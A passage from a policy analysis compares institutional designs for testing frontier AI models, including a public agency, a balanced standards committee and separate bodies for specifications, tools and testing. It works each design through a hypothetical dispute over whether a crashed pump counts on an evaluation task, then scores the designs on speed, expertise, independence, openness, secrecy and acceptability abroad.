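In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei argues that models now resemble cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if made carelessly.

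He would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing, so an agency that writes every task is only one version of his idea. The detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay starts further from that version. Developers would run their own evaluations and, within six months of the law's passage, would also have to engage an independent evaluator to examine their models and review their risk reports. Anthropic adds that a government agency would ideally be able to do this work and might eventually replace the private evaluators.

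The plan also starts without a benchmark threshold. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

For the pump dispute, assume Congress has added such a threshold and the agency writes the tasks and must answer a technical objection within two weeks. An agency engineer reads the logs, confirms the crash and decides whether it counts. The developer gets an answer by about day 14 from an official who has no competing model to protect.

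The outcome depends on which of Anthropic's suggested safeguards Congress adopts. One would require the agency to go to court before penalising a developer or blocking a model. If the developer skipped the assessment after the agency ruled that the crash counted, the agency would have to sue, and the developer would dispute the score in court. Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary measures, for imminent catastrophic risks. One stopped pump on a practice network is unlikely to qualify, so the developer might be able to release the model on day 30 and argue about it afterwards.

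Another safeguard would allow the agency to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of risk. This makes sense when someone else does the evaluating, but if the agency is also the evaluator, it can make the finding that permits it to act, so the safeguard constrains it much less.

Anthropic wants the agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. If this review also covered the tasks once scores mattered, the water engineer could use it to argue that crashes should count, though not in time for this release. Meanwhile, the regulator relies on its own test. It can inspect everything, but no outsider checks the result unless the agency invites someone to.

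The usual objection is that governments can't pay for the expertise they need. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the US testing centre's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and no computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that expertise in testing advanced models has increasingly moved into private companies.

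These problems come more from one centre's underfunding than from public testing itself, since the centre's British counterpart has about eight times the budget. The government could also pay for students' training in return for a period of public service, as US intelligence agencies do to compete with private salaries, but producing experienced evaluators this way would take several years.

Much of the rest of Anthropic's system doesn't exist yet either, and much of the work of building it would fall to policymakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a rival plan from OpenAI, whose evaluator, unlike Anthropic's agency, couldn't block a release. Most of what that plan needed, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, still had to be built.

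Agencies may also be losing the independence that makes them attractive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) predicts that two Supreme Court decisions will weaken neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A White House could press the agency to ignore the crash or to count it, depending on whether it liked the developer.

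In November 2026, Amodei tried to answer this worry with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still wants the government to be able to block a release, but through a well-defined procedure that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions.

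Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgement calls will be hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is in a poor state. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own. The pump dispute supports his point about judgement calls. A procedure can guarantee the developer a reasoned answer, but an official still has to decide whether a crash is the kind of harm the law is about.

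### An accredited, balanced committee

None of the leading AI proposals of 2026 uses a traditional standards committee, so the best examples of this design come from outside AI evaluation. One is NIST's accredited process for biometric data standards, which limits the share of participants from any one interest category, requires written answers to objections and allows appeals.

Supporters can point out that US agencies already have to consider standards of this kind before writing their own. A balanced committee also includes organizations that the other designs tend to leave out, such as hospitals, water companies and consumer groups. Its members must give written reasons, which helps a court or a foreign government understand how the committee reached its decision.

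Assume the committee has 21 members, seven of them from developers, that changing a task takes a two-thirds vote, and that NIST's timetable applies. The developer files its objection on the first day, and the staff send out a ballot immediately. Voting closes on day 30, the day the developer planned to release the model. If anyone has an unresolved objection, members get another 30 days to reconsider their votes, so the result may not be final until day 60. An appeal would take longer and would mostly concern whether the committee had followed its procedure.

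The two-thirds rule now works against the developers. Before the committee admitted the task, their seven members and one ally could have blocked it. Once the task is in the suite, changing it takes 14 votes. Even if all seven developers thought the scoring was wrong, they would need seven more members to agree, and some developers might prefer to see a competitor's model covered.

The water engineer does better here than under any other design. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and she could apply to join the committee or send a comment that it would have to answer. A mixed committee is also good at weighing her argument, because it depends on how much a water company's customers would suffer from a crash.

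The regulator relies on a score that includes the disputed task, together with a record of the objections. It knows that many kinds of people agreed to the task, but not yet whether the scoring program works as they intended.

Slowness is therefore the main criticism. Defenders could reply that the committee only needs to vote once, on the principle that only deliberate control of the pump counts, and can let staff apply it to the logs. But somebody has to write down the principle before the dispute, and this committee hadn't thought about crashes. A quick letter of interpretation from the chair would fit the timetable, but in the 1970s a letter of that kind helped a boiler company's officials damage a rival.

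Secrecy is the other weak point. Members can't vote sensibly on a practice network they haven't seen, and ANSI's rules are meant for drafts that everyone with an interest may read. The committee could let a few cleared reviewers study the network and report back. The other members would then have to trust the reviewers, and the committee would be less open than its supporters claim.

### Separate bodies for rules, tools and testing

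Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that any allocation of board seats can make a single organisation independent enough, so they would divide its work between separately funded bodies.

- One would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No AI company's money could pay for this.
- Another would build the testing tools that all evaluators share. Developers would pay for these, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium.
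- Institutions with a record of serving the public would test the models. The article suggests pairing a national security research organisation such as RAND with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearances would pass on what the government knew about current threats but wouldn't write the tests. Ratings would be public, findings would go confidentially to the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

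The Federation of American Scientists addresses the related question of who pays and chooses the evaluator. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers could no longer pick the most lenient firm. The federation wants Congress to act because it expects federal agencies to become less independent, and it hopes private auditors under public oversight can make up for some of that loss.

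Combining the two plans is an assumption, since different people wrote them for different purposes, but they fit together fairly well. In the pump dispute, the clearinghouse has already assigned an evaluator. The evaluator examines the logs while the engineers who maintain the shared tools rerun the task. They confirm the crash by day 7 and ask the specification body whether a crash counts as taking control. If that body replies within ten days and the evaluator needs three more to issue a new score, the developer has its answer by day 20.

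That timetable is optimistic because neither plan sets deadlines for a dispute over one task. The bodies could also disagree about which of them should handle it. The specification body might call the crash a software fault, and the engineers might reply that their program did what the specification required. Someone would need the authority to assign the question to one of them and require an answer. The clearinghouse could do this if Congress authorized it.

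The developer can submit evidence to the evaluator and the engineers, but it has no financial influence over the people who decide what counts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, so the water engineer could ask one of those organisations to take up her argument. The regulator relies on an evaluator that the developer didn't choose, and that evaluator applies a definition that no AI company paid for.

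The separation is incomplete, because a scoring program is one of the shared tools. The developer and its competitors would be paying for the software that determines whether a stopped pump counts as a pass. The proposal's defenders could answer that the specification body would write the scoring rule and the engineers would only implement it, but in this dispute the rule was short and the important question was what the program did in a case nobody had foreseen. The evaluator should therefore be able to overrule the program.

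Funding is another difficulty. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy insist on neutral funding for the specifications but don't name a source. Money from Congress could shrink with the next budget. A few foundations might be steadier but would have their own influence. The clearinghouse's fees depend on developers opting in, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out unless regulators or customers insist on an audit.

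Three organisations also need more experts than one does, and the field already has too few. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a profession rather than just a step towards a job at a developer. They concede that no institution has yet tested frontier models at scale.

They also have doubts about the kind of threshold in this example. They would rather certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring than one model's result on one benchmark at one time, and they want any early result to be trusted only provisionally. A regulator that followed this advice wouldn't let the pump task alone determine the legal decision. Whether the model scored 60.0% or 59.5%, the regulator would examine it more closely and base the decision on more evidence. That seems wise, although the developer would be less able to predict the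 decision.

Real proposals mix designs. Anthropic, for instance, also warns about developers shopping for lenient evaluators, and suggests pooled industry funding and random assignment. The agency it proposes could therefore work alongside something like the clearinghouse.

### How the designs score

The designs differ in their likely answers as well as their speed. A board of developers would probably rule that a crash doesn't count, particularly if several members had models near the threshold. An agency might well count it, since officials expect more blame for missing a dangerous model than for an unnecessary assessment. The balanced committee would leave the pass in place until it voted. An independent specification body's decision is harder to guess, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the decision would depend on the arguments.

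The table shows each design's score from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) under the assumptions made for the pump dispute. The scores are judgements, and a one-point difference means little.

| | Developer-run body | Supervised self-regulator | Public agency | Balanced committee | Separate bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5: staff and board can rule within a week | 4: a ruling by day 20, but the supervisor may take longer | 3: a ruling by day 14, but a lawsuit could last months | 1: the ballot may end after the release | 3: day 20 if three bodies cooperate |
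| Expertise | 5: the developers' own engineers | 4: industry money pays competitive salaries | 2: low budget and few experienced staff | 3: broad knowledge, but few members have run advanced models | 3: good specialists, spread thinly |
| Independence | 1: the developer's rivals decide | 3: a public supervisor, but industry pays | 3: no industry money, but exposed to political pressure | 3: limits on seats, but companies can afford more staff time | 4: no AI money behind the definitions, though some behind the software |
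| Openness to challenge | 1: outsiders have no right to an answer | 2: appeals are likely, but Hassabis doesn't describe them | 3: courts for the developer, a yearly review for others | 4: anyone affected can object, though appeals are mostly procedural | 3: seats for public-interest groups, but no procedure for single tasks |
| Protection of secrets | 2: competitors may see tasks and each other's results | 3: held-out tests, but one tempting target for spies | 4: the government already has secure facilities and cleared staff | 1: many members need to see each task | 3: planned levels of secrecy, but three bodies to protect |
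| Acceptability abroad | 1: three American companies control it | 2: American and funded by industry | 2: answers to one government | 4: close to accepted principles for international standards, if foreigners can join | 3: seats for allies, but a US clearinghouse |

Several of these scores could change without a new design. The agency's 2 for expertise reflects the US testing centre's current budget, and would probably rise to 3 or 4 if Congress funded the centre as generously as Britain funds its institute. The self-regulator's 2 for openness would rise if its founders wrote an appeals procedure with deadlines. The developer-run body's 1 for independence would be much harder to raise, because adding enough outsiders to its board and giving a public official a veto would turn it into the supervised self-regulator.

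The column totals are 19 points for the separate bodies, 18 for the supervised self-regulator, 17 for the agency, 16 for the committee and 15 for the developer-run body. These totals depend on the weights, as the total score of any suite does. If speed and expertise counted double, the self-regulator would lead with 26, and the developer-run body would rise from last place to tie for second with the separate bodies at 25. If independence and openness counted double instead, the separate bodies would lead with 26, the self-regulator, the agency and the committee would each have 23, and the developer-run body would be last with 17.
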